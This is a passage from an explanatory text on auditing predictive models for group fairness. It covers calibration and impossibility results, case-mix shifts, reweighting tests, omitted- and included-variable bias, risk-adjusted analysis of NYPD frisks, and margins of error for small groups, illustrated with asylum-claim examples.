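Doctors call the same problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the cutoff between sick and healthy. Its recall therefore depends on how many of the sick people are mild cases. A pregnancy test, for example, would have higher recall at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes more women in the earliest stages. In two of their simulations, 20% of people were sick. Recall was 85% when many people were near the cutoff and 98% when the sick and the healthy were further apart. So two groups can have the same base rate and still differ in recall because one has more borderline cases.

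### A calibrated score with one threshold

A better model may not close the gap. Suppose a model gives each claim a calibrated score, meaning that in both groups, officials granted 20% of the claims scored 0.2, 40% of those scored 0.4, and so on. The model predicts a grant whenever the score is above 0.5.

| Score | Group A: claims | Group A: granted | Group B: claims | Group B: granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
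| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, and the threshold is the same for everyone. Yet most of the metrics differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% (500 of 600) | 50% (200 of 400) |
| False positive rate | 50% (200 of 400) | 17% (100 of 600) |
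| Precision | 71% (500 of 700) | 67% (200 of 300) |
| Accuracy | 70% (700 of 1,000) | 70% (700 of 1,000) |

Recall is lower in group B because half of its grants went to claims with scores of 0.2 or 0.4, compared with a sixth of group A's grants. Group B has more claims in that range. These claims looked weak based on their features, but officials granted some of them.

Accuracy is equal in the example above, so an auditor who compared only overall error rates would find no difference between the groups. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used the overall error rate as their main metric in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. Their company's software recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request for further review. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 requests and treated a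 difference of up to 5 percentage points between groups as negligible. Most comparisons were within that margin, and the evidence on race was inconclusive. They had good reason not to compare approval rates, because groups such as men and women may need different treatments under different guidelines, and they also ran a regression that controlled for the guideline. But their error rate combines wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals, so two groups can have the same rate, as in the example, while one gets far more errors in its favour.

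Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for group B alone would raise its recall to 80% and its false positive rate to 47%, close to group A's figures, but would reduce its precision to 53%. The model would also predict a grant for a group B claim scored 0.4 and a refusal for a group A claim with the same score.

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) object to that kind of result in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*. On the definition they use, decisions are fair if everyone whose true probability of the outcome is above a single threshold gets the same decision, whatever their group. In their experiments, enforcing group metrics often moved decisions further from that standard. They add that the standard is usable only with objective outcomes, such as whether a searched car contained a weapon, and with data that represent the whole population. Asylum records don't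 meet the first condition, because a probability of being granted asylum depends on what officials tend to do. (Differences in score distributions also complicate outcome tests, which compare how often decisions turned out well.)

### Criteria that cannot all hold

The differences in the example follow from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017) shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that four quantities are tied together within any group. If p is the base rate, then

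false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

To see why, suppose officials granted a fraction p of N claims. The model correctly predicts recall × pN grants, and for each of these it wrongly predicts (1 − precision) / precision grants. Dividing the total number of wrong grant predictions by the (1 − p)N refused claims gives a false positive rate of [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall. This is 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.50 for group A above and 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.17 for group B.

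If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the ratio of the false positive rate to recall must differ between them, so the two rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is perfect precision, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both. Both were correct about the figures. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.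 ("Positive" here means a prediction of reoffending, which is bad for the defendant.)

The tool could still be unfair. Chouldechova notes that if judges punished high-risk defendants more severely, then among defendants who would never reoffend, black defendants would on average get harsher sentences than white ones. She also warns that the data include only crimes that police detected, which could be misleading if detection rates differ by race.

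Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

- the score is calibrated within each group;
- the average score of people who are truly negative is the same in each group;
- the average score of people who are truly positive is the same in each group.

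All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, this can hold in both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the calibrated example, granted claims have an average score of 0.67 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and refused claims have an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

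Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a panel of human experts who gave calibrated probabilities would face the same conflict.

Neither result rules out equal recall if false positive rates can differ. With base rates of 60% and 40%, two groups could both have 80% precision and 75% recall, but their false positive rates would then be 28% and 13%. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy one error constraint, such as equal recall, but that no method of doing this does better than replacing a share of the predictions with random ones.

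The conflict between equalized odds and equal precision depends on unequal base rates, which suggests comparing only similar people. Beigang (2023) proposed this in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, arguing that the conflict would vanish if the two groups were perfectly matched. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tried it on COMPAS in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. They paired black and white defendants who had the same sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 percentage points in the full data to 8, or to 12.5 when they matched on broad bands of age and prior convictions instead.

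Matching also changed the sample. In the exactly matched data, 51% of defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a different population. But Chouldechova also found, using regression, that the recorded features explain a good part of the gap but not all of it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

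### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues explain more generally when case mix accounts for a gap. They write X for the features, Y for the label and R for the model's score, and distinguish four simple ways the data for two groups can differ.

| | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of X | The chance that Y = 1, given X | Group A has more documents, but officials treat equally documented claims alike |
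| Outcome shift | The chance that Y = 1, given X | The distribution of X | The files look alike, but officials grant more of group A's claims |
| Label shift | The base rate | The distribution of X, given Y | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both |
| Presentation shift | The distribution of X, given Y | The base rate | A disease is equally common in both groups but has different symptoms |

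The features influence the label in covariate and outcome shift, while the label influences the features in label and presentation shift, as when a disease causes symptoms. Real data may combine several of these shifts, and the paper calls the combination complex shift.

An asylum claim fits both descriptions, depending on which label is used. The recorded decision comes after the file and partly results from it, while merit comes before the file, because persecution leaves evidence such as scars, police records and witnesses. With merit as the label, the earlier example of missing documents is a presentation shift, because equal shares of the two groups deserved asylum but the documents supported fewer of group B's deserving claims.

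Pfohl and colleagues then consider the best possible predictor, whose score is the true chance that Y = 1 given the information it has. In each of these settings, this predictor can still perform unequally across groups on at least one metric. It guarantees equal recall only under label shift, and only if it does not use group membership.

Adding group membership to a model can raise its accuracy while creating a gap in recall between groups. Suppose officials granted 500 of group A's 1,000 claims and 100 of group B's 1,000. In both groups, 80% of the granted claims and 20% of the refused ones included a supporting letter. Officials granted 480 of the 760 claims with a letter (63%), so a model that uses only the letter will predict a grant for each of them. Its recall is 80% in both groups. But officials granted 80% of group A's claims with a letter and only 31% of group B's, so a model that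 also uses group membership will predict refusal for every claim in group B. This model is more accurate (85% against 80%), but its recall is 80% in group A and zero in group B.

Under one definition, a control variable explains a gap in performance between groups if the gap disappears once the variable has the same distribution in each group.

| | Model without group membership | Best possible model with group membership | Any other model with group membership |
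|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X explains the gap, and so does R if the model is the best possible | X or R | No guarantee |
| Label shift | Y | R | No guarantee |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | No guarantee | R | No guarantee |

Under covariate shift, cases with the same features X have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. A model that ignores the group also gives them the same score, so differences in X explain a gap in performance between groups. For the best model that uses group membership, a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a positive label in every group, so a gap can come only from differences in the share of each group that has each score.

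### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To test whether a variable explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group. For a group a, the steps are:

1. Choose a metric, such as recall, and a control variable V, which may be X, Y or R.
2. Estimate the chance that a case with a given value of V belongs to group a.
3. Weight every case in the population, including those in group a, in proportion to that chance. The weighted population now has the same distribution of V as the group.
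4. Compute the metric on the weighted population. Call the result M_a.
5. Subtract it from the group's own figure: T_a = (metric in group a) − M_a.

If V explains the gap, T_a should be zero apart from sampling error.

In the calibrated example, V is the score and the group is B. Each score has 500 claims, and group B's share of them is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% as the score rises. Officials granted 100, 200, 300 and 400 claims at the four scores. Multiplying these by group B's share gives 80, 120, 120 and 80, or 400 weighted grants in total. Of these, 200 have scores above 0.5, so M_B is 50%. Group B's own recall is also 50%, so T_B is zero and the distribution of scores fully explains the gap.

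If officials had granted only half as many group B claims at every score, and the scores had stayed the same, group B's recall would still be 50% (100 of 200), so the ordinary comparison would not change. But the weighted population's recall would be 56% (168 of 300), so T_B would be −6 points. Recall is a poor choice here because it leaves out refused claims. The change would be clearer in precision, which would be 33% in group B and 56% in the weighted population, for a T_B of −23 points.

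An auditor could instead reweight group B to resemble the whole population, but a type of claim that is rare in group B would then get a very large weight, and a few cases could determine the result. Weights proportional to the chance of belonging to the group avoid this because that chance is never above one. The shared mix of Cai and colleagues is another solution, and Pfohl and colleagues got broadly similar results with it.

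### Simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, where they knew which kind of shift was present. For each setting they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and evaluated them on the rest. The results generally agreed with the table of control variables. For models that did not use group membership, controlling for X removed the differences only under covariate shift or when the features nearly identified the group. Controlling for Y removed them only under label shift.

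Adding group membership generally improved the models, except in those same two situations. But it did not reliably improve recall. Often recall improved while the false positive rate got worse, or the reverse.

They also used California census records from 2013 to 2018 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person with a low income had public health insurance. Base rates differed widely by race and ethnicity. In the income data, for example, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned above the cutoff. The features explained much of the difference in performance between groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people in different groups had different chances of having public insurance even when their recorded features were the same.

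The causal structure behind the census data is unknown, so these results can't confirm the theory as the simulations do. They show how an auditor might use the theory to test whether an assumption such as covariate shift is plausible. Model fit also matters. The income model without race was poorly calibrated for a small combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suspect that the shared model fitted this group badly because the data included so few of its members.

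### A gap that disappears may still be the model's fault

Standardising cannot show whether a model does worse on some cases because they are harder or because the model is bad. In the opening example, the model found 90% of simple grants and 50% of complex ones. That may be the best anyone could do on complex claims with the information in the file, or the developers may have trained the model mostly on simple claims, and a better one might find 80% of the complex grants. In either case, the gap between groups disappears after standardising.

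Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, even a very poor model will pass the test that controls for X if it does not use group membership, because it is equally poor for everyone with the same features. Controlling for R has a similar weakness, since a badly fitted model with serious fairness problems can still give scores that mean the same thing in each group. An auditor assessing a model before deployment therefore also needs to find out whether the model could be improved, for instance by adding features or collecting more examples of the types of case it predicts badly.

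Features that nearly identify the group cause another problem. If almost no one in group A has the same features as anyone in group B, then controlling for X will seem to explain any difference. The harsh office where only group B filed claims is an example: once the auditor controls for the office, the test cannot detect that officials there refused every deserving claim. (Controlling for a feature through which discrimination works can conceal discrimination even when the groups overlap.)

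The method also assumes that predicting the label accurately for every group is the right goal, and that the data record the label without bias and represent the relevant population. Pfohl and colleagues warn against taking these assumptions for granted. They show that if entry into the dataset depends on the label together with either the features or the group, then even with the best model for the recorded cases, the same score may mean different things for different groups in the full population. Published refugee decisions probably have this problem, because refused claimants are far more likely to appeal and some are better placed to do so than others.

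### When the label is an official's decision

When the label is the recorded decision, controlling for X tests the officials as much as the model. For the best model that does not use group membership, the paper shows that this is a test of whether the label is independent of group given the features. For asylum, it tests whether officials granted claims with the same recorded features at the same rate in both groups, which is much closer to the question of discrimination than a comparison of raw recall. If the rates differ, either officials treated similar claims differently or they knew something relevant that the features leave out. If the rates are the same, the recall gap reflects the mix of cases, though officials may still have acted unfairly in ways that the features do not show.

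Controlling for R can be misleading here. In the earlier example, officials granted half as many group B claims at every score. If they did so out of prejudice, and a developer retrains the model on their decisions with group membership as an input, the new model will correctly learn that group B's chances are half as good. It will lower group B's scores from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. None of the new scores is above 0.5, so recall in group B falls to zero while group A's stays at 83%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so an auditor who controls for R will find that T_B is zero and attribute the 83-point gap to the distribution of scores, even though prejudice lowered group B's scores.

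Recall is computed only over granted claims, so officials also influence the mix of cases when they choose which claims to grant. Suppose each group has 300 simple and 300 complex claims that deserve asylum. Officials grant all 600 in group A, but in group B they grant all the simple claims and only 100 of the complex ones. If the model again finds 90% of simple grants and 50% of complex ones, its recall is 70% in group A (420 of 600) and 80% in group B (320 of 400). Recall is higher for the group that officials treated unfairly, because the wrongful refusals removed 200 of its complex claims from the calculation. Standardising would close the gap but would not reveal those refusals.

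The audit by Selvaraj and colleagues has the same limit. Controlling for the guideline accounts for differences in the treatments that groups request. But if the nurses had been stricter with one group under every guideline, software that copied them faithfully would still have had equally low error rates for every group. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by comparing approval rates within each guideline, or grant rates within each type of asylum claim, because those rates include the people who were refused. Equal rates within each guideline or claim type, however, do not show whether the difference in the mix of cases is itself unjust.

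## Missing information and small samples

Standardising can adjust only for recorded features. An auditor's data rarely include testimony, the way a claimant answers questions, or documents that arrive on the day. Such information may matter more in some groups than in others, as the example of missing documents showed. For instance, people whose claims rest on a belief or a sexual orientation that no document can prove depend heavily on their testimony.

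### How missing facts lower recall

Suppose officials consider two facts about each claim. The file records whether the claimant comes from a war zone, but not whether a witness supports the story at the hearing.

| | Group A: claims | Group A: granted | Group B: claims | Group B: granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War zone, witness | 480 | 432 | 120 | 108 |
| War zone, no witness | 320 | 48 | 80 | 12 |
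| Elsewhere, witness | 60 | 48 | 240 | 192 |
| Elsewhere, no witness | 140 | 12 | 560 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 360 |

In every row, officials granted the same share of claims in both groups. But a model whose only input is where claimants come from will give every war-zone claim a score of 0.6 and every other claim 0.3, the average grant rates for those claims. With a threshold of 0.5, its recall against the record is 89% in group A (480 of 540) and 33% in group B (120 of 360). Most of group B's successful claimants came from outside war zones and won because of a witness. The model has no data on witnesses, so it gives their claims the same score as all the other claims from those places.

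Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, gives a general formula for this effect. Her setting is lending, and her lender estimates each applicant's ability to repay from financial data. If ability and the estimation errors follow normal distributions, an applicant with a given true ability can expect the score

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability within the group that the data capture. With perfect data, γ is 1 and the score equals the ability. With poor data, γ is near 0 and everyone's score is close to the group average.

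For example, suppose the average ability is 0 in one group and −1 in the other, and one applicant from each group has a true ability of 1. If γ is 0.8, their expected scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If γ is 0.4, they are 0.4 and −0.2. The applicants are equally able to repay, but with the lower γ the gap between their expected scores is three times as large, and a lender that requires a positive score will probably reject the applicant from the second group.

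The lender in this model never sees which group an applicant belongs to, but the scores still move towards the group averages because income, debt and similar features differ between the groups. Reich illustrated this with an American census survey, using only assets, debt and monthly income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. People with no more than a high school degree were less likely to be classified as creditworthy than more educated people, even among those who did pay.

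She also proved that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the group with the lower base rate can match the other group's recall in only two ways. Either its share of the positive predictions is larger than its share of the actual positives, or its predictions are more reliable. Part of the reason is visible in the definition of recall, which can be written as

recall = precision × (predicted grants / actual grants).

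If the group with the lower base rate has no more predicted grants per actual grant than the other group, the two groups can have the same recall only if the lower-base-rate group's precision is at least as high as the other group's.

### Adding features and watching the gap

An auditor who suspects that missing information explains a gap can add some of it to the model and measure the gap again. In the example, suppose the auditor obtains the hearing records and adds whether there was a witness. The model now predicts a grant whenever there was one. Recall stays at 89% in group A (480 of 540) and rises to 83% in group B (300 of 360), so the gap falls from 56 points to 6. The remaining 6 points come from case mix.

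The auditor should use the same test cases and threshold before and after adding features, so that nothing else changes. It also helps to choose the features in advance, because some combination will probably shrink almost any gap by chance.

If adding features shrinks the gap, missing information was at least part of why the model predicted one group's grants less well. A gap that stays the same is harder to interpret, since the auditor may have added the wrong features. New features can also widen the gap, for instance if only one group's hearings have transcripts.

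The test measures the model's predictions and provides only limited evidence about whether the officials were fair. Suppose an auditor adds to the model the official's finding on whether the claimant was credible. That finding nearly determines the outcome, so recall will rise towards 100% in every group, whether or not officials assessed credibility fairly. The best features for this test are facts that existed before the official formed a view, such as the list of witnesses or the date a document arrived.

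### Omitted-variable bias in grant rates

When an auditor compares grant rates, missing information causes a different error, called omitted-variable bias, which arises when the analyst does not control for a legitimate factor. Suppose officials grant 80% of claims when the claimant brings original identity papers to the hearing and 20% when the claimant does not, regardless of group. In group A, 70% of claimants bring them, compared with 40% in group B. The grant rates are then 62% and 44%. An auditor whose data do not show who brought papers will find an unexplained gap of 18 points, which is the effect of the papers (60 points) multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups bring them (0.3). If group B had brought papers more often than group A, the same omission could have hidden discrimination against group B.

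A gap in grant rates can occur without a gap in recall, and vice versa. If the groups in this example are the same size, the overall grant rate is 53%, so a model with no features would predict a grant for everyone. Its recall would be 100% in both groups, despite the 18-point gap in grant rates. In the first section's example of missing documents, grant rates were equal but recall differed by 30 points.

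Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider omitted-variable bias normal. Analysts can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision, and most of what they leave out is probably at least weakly correlated with race or sex. The obvious response, controlling for as much as possible in a "kitchen sink" regression, can cause the opposite error.

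### Included-variable bias

Included-variable bias is the error that arises in a group comparison when the analyst controls for a factor through which discrimination works. Jung and colleagues, who take the term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, give the example of redlining, the historical American practice of denying mortgages and federal loan insurance to people from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial difference, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

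In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held a company's promotion requirement unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent. The company required a high school diploma, which excluded most of its black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have missed this effect, because it would have compared black and white employees with the same education.

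Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the work, give a simple model of the case. Half of the employees are black and half have diplomas. Experience runs from 0 to 1 and is distributed equally in every group. The company promotes nobody without a diploma, and promotes a person with one with a probability equal to their experience. If the correlation between being black and having a diploma is ρ, then

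- controlling for experience and diploma, the racial gap in promotion is zero;
- controlling for experience only, the gap is ρ/2.

If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas. On average, the company promotes 15% of black employees and 35% of white employees, a gap of 20 points. Both regressions describe the data correctly. The first shows that the company applied its rule equally, and the second shows how the rule affected people with equal experience.

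The example is easy because the Court had already ruled that the diploma was irrelevant. Most features have some legitimate relevance and some connection with group membership. Ayres suggested including such features but capping their effect at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues think this is hard in practice, because someone has to choose and defend the cap.

The official's credibility finding is the hardest feature to classify in asylum cases. Suppose officials believe 600 of 1,000 claimants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, they grant 90% of the claims they believe and 5% of the rest.

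| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant rate, all claims | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Grant rate, claimant believed | 90% | 90% | None |
| Grant rate, claimant not believed | 5% | 5% | None |

The same figures could arise in two cases. In the first, the officials judged honesty correctly and more people in group A were telling the truth. An auditor who leaves out the officials' finding on honesty then commits omitted-variable bias and reports 17 points of discrimination that did not occur. In the second, the two groups were equally truthful, and an auditor who controls for the finding commits included-variable bias and misses all 17 points of discrimination.

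An auditor can report both comparisons and the assumptions behind each. But it is more useful to treat the credibility finding as a separate decision and check whether officials believed people in the two groups equally often when their testimony had similar inconsistencies or when they had waited equally long to apply. This requires a record of the testimony other than the official's written reasons, because those tend to favour the outcome.

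### Comparing people of equal risk

Jung and colleagues proposed risk-adjusted regression, which avoids choosing control variables one by one. The method works where a decision has a clear purpose and later events show whether the decision served it. They applied it to the New York Police Department's frisks of people it had stopped in the street. Officers may pat down someone's clothing if they believe the person has a weapon, so the relevant risk is the probability that a frisk would find one.

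The method has three steps:

1. Use everything recorded before the frisk to estimate each person's risk.
2. Compare frisk rates between racial groups, controlling only for the estimated risk.
3. Work out how much the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

A feature such as the neighbourhood can therefore affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicts weapons. In the second step, the regression is

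log[Pr(frisk) / (1 − Pr(frisk))] = group term + g(risk),

where g is a function that the analyst chooses to describe how frisk rates change with risk. The group term is zero for white people. For any other group, raising e to the power of the group term gives that group's odds of being frisked relative to white people of the same risk.

The 2019 study used 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. Officers had filled in a standard form for each stop, giving the time, place, suspected crime and reasons. The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 and used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people whom officers had not frisked.

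Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked for black and Hispanic people, relative to white people, depended greatly on which factors the analysis controlled for.

| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| All recorded features | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
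| Estimated risk | About 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white people whom officers stopped had a higher average estimated risk of having a weapon (2.7%) than the black people (1.5%) or Hispanic people (1.7%) they stopped. Controlling for everything made the disparity much smaller, partly because the form included reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which were poor predictors of whether a person had a weapon. The researchers had already left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race, but this did not prevent the problem.

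To check the method, they also built an artificial population in which race had no direct influence on frisks. Officers in this population still gave weight to features unrelated to weapons, and the true risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 for black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. The kitchen-sink regression found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures. The kitchen-sink result was correct as a test of disparate treatment but wrong as a test of disparate impact, which the method measures.

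The method compares people who appeared equally risky beforehand, rather than people with the same outcome, as equal opportunity does. Jung and colleagues prefer this comparison because differences in the groups' risk distributions alone can produce a gap in equal opportunity, as happened with the calibrated score in the previous section.

Jung and colleagues found that officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every level of risk. Among low-risk people, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people, but among high-risk people the order was reversed. A single number can hide this reversal, and whether it shows black or Hispanic people faring worse depends on how the analyst averages over risk.

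The results also assume that the risk of a weapon is the only good reason to frisk. A police department might argue that frisks deter crime in dangerous areas even when few people there are armed. The researchers therefore added location to the last regression, but they warn that each extra control can bring back included-variable bias.

### What if the risk estimates are wrong?

The estimates assume that people whom officers frisked were as likely to have a weapon as people with the same recorded features whom officers did not frisk. That would be false if officers noticed something the form did not record, such as a nervous answer. The third step is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong an assumption must be before a conclusion changes.

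In the 2019 version, the analyst assumes that there is one hidden cue, which each person either has or lacks. The analyst then picks assumed values for how common the cue is in each racial group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds that the person has a weapon. Given these values, the observed data determine the rest.

Suppose that in one type of stop, officers frisk 50% of people and find weapons in 2% of the frisks. Suppose also that half of the people stopped have the cue, and that it triples both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon. Officers must then be frisking 63% of people with the cue and 37% of those without it. For 2% of frisks to find a weapon, the risk of having one must be about 2.6% with the cue and 0.9% without it. Most of the people not frisked lack the cue, so their average risk is about 1.5%, which is lower than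 the original estimate of 2%.

The analyst recalculates the racial disparity with the corrected risks, repeats this for many combinations of assumptions, and reports the highest and lowest results. Jung and colleagues allowed the cue to occur at any frequency in each group and to raise each of the odds by up to a factor of three.

They chose that limit after deleting 20 variables about the circumstances of the stop from their artificial data and finding that a range based on tripled odds easily included the true disparity. In the real data, black and Hispanic people remained more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk throughout the range. A hidden cue would need to be common and closely related to risk, frisks and race to change the result much.

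The later version replaces these assumptions with one number, the average difference between estimated and true risk. It searches for the set of true risks that would change the disparity most, while keeping the average true risk of frisked people equal to their average estimated risk. An average error of 0.7 percentage points corresponds to severe confounding in the researchers' simulation, and is large compared with a base rate of 1.7%. The citywide result was more robust to such an error than the results for separate areas. In the precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not white, an error of that size could have reversed the disparity, or concealed one about ten times as large as the estimate.

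Asylum decisions have no outcome comparable to finding a weapon. An auditor could replace risk with a model's estimate of the chance that officials would grant the claim, but that estimate can reflect the officials' prejudice, as in the previous section's example of the retrained model.

### Margins of error

Recall measured on a small sample is uncertain, even if the model has all the relevant information. The denominator of recall is the number of grants in the group, which can be far smaller than the number of claims. For example, a group with 1,000 claims and a 4% grant rate has only 40 grants.

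If recall is r and there are n grants, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[r(1 − r) / n].

For recall of 85% on 40 grants, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from 74% to 96%. With 400 grants, the margin would be 3.5 points. The simple formula for this margin fails when recall is close to 100%. If the model finds all 40 grants, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which is a better method, gives a range of 91% to 100%.

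A gap between two groups is less certain than either recall figure alone. Its margin is

1.96 × √[r_A(1 − r_A) / n_A + r_B(1 − r_B) / n_B].

Suppose recall is 90% on 400 grants in group A and 85% on 40 grants in group B. The gap is 5 points with a margin of error of 11 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point advantage for group B to a 16-point disadvantage. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, so collecting more claims from group A would hardly help. The auditor would need about 300 grants from group B to reduce the margin to 5 points.

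These formulas treat each grant as independent. If a few judges wrote most of the decisions and each has a recognisable style, the model's errors will tend to cluster by judge. With ten grants per judge and a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same judge, the 11-point margin becomes 15 points.

A confidence interval also accounts only for error due to chance. If a tribunal publishes an unrepresentative selection of its decisions, a larger sample of the published decisions will give a narrower interval around the wrong figure.

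### The largest of many gaps

Auditors often compare many groups and report the largest gap. This exaggerates the differences, because the group with the highest measured recall was probably lucky and the group with the lowest was probably unlucky. Suppose true recall is 85% in each of ten groups with 40 grants each. The highest and lowest measured recall will still differ by about 17 points on average, compared with about 6 points with only two groups.

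If an auditor tests ten independent comparisons for significance at the 5% level and none of them reflects a real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rarer but also makes real differences harder to detect.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways of summarising differences across many groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean. Microsoft's Fairlearn and other fairness audit tools use several of them. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. An auditor who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model treats language groups more unequally than age groups just because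 there are more of them.

The variance of recall across groups is the easiest of the six to correct, because its expected value is

true variance + average sampling variance.

The sampling variance of each group's recall is r(1 − r)/n, so an auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the variance of the measured recalls. In the example with ten equal groups, the expected variance of the measured recalls is about 0.0032, all of it due to sampling, so the corrected variance is zero on average. This correction dates from the 1950s and is common in studies that combine the results of many experiments.

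Calculating an interval for the corrected figure is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples at random from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. But each new sample adds its own random error to the error in the original sample, which nearly doubles the sampling variance. The ordinary correction removes only about half of that variance, so Lum and colleagues derived a second correction that removes the variance from both sources.

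The intervals were tested on simulated data with 100 groups and 5,000 people. A 95% interval should include the true variance in about 95% of trials.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
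| Unequal size, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model performed equally well for every group, the uncorrected intervals never included the true disparity of zero, so an auditor who relied on them would have wrongly found a disparity every time.

The researchers then trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that recall differed by race and by age, but with both corrections the intervals included zero. Only about 15 of the roughly 14,650 people in the test data (0.1%) were in the oldest age group, and recall is calculated only from people who earned more than $50,000.

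Some groups have so few people that large differences in recall could exist without being detectable, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that the groups have equal recall.

### Estimating recall in very small groups

Groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records of 5,000 people with diabetes. The records include 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the people with the worst results.

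They instead use information from related groups. If a model misses many patients over 80, and slightly more women than men, those patterns give some indication of how it performs for Hispanic women over 80. They fit a regression that predicts each group's performance from its characteristics and their combinations, with a penalty that discourages large effects unless the data support them. The estimate for a large group stays close to its own measured figure, while the estimate for a tiny group depends more on the general pattern.

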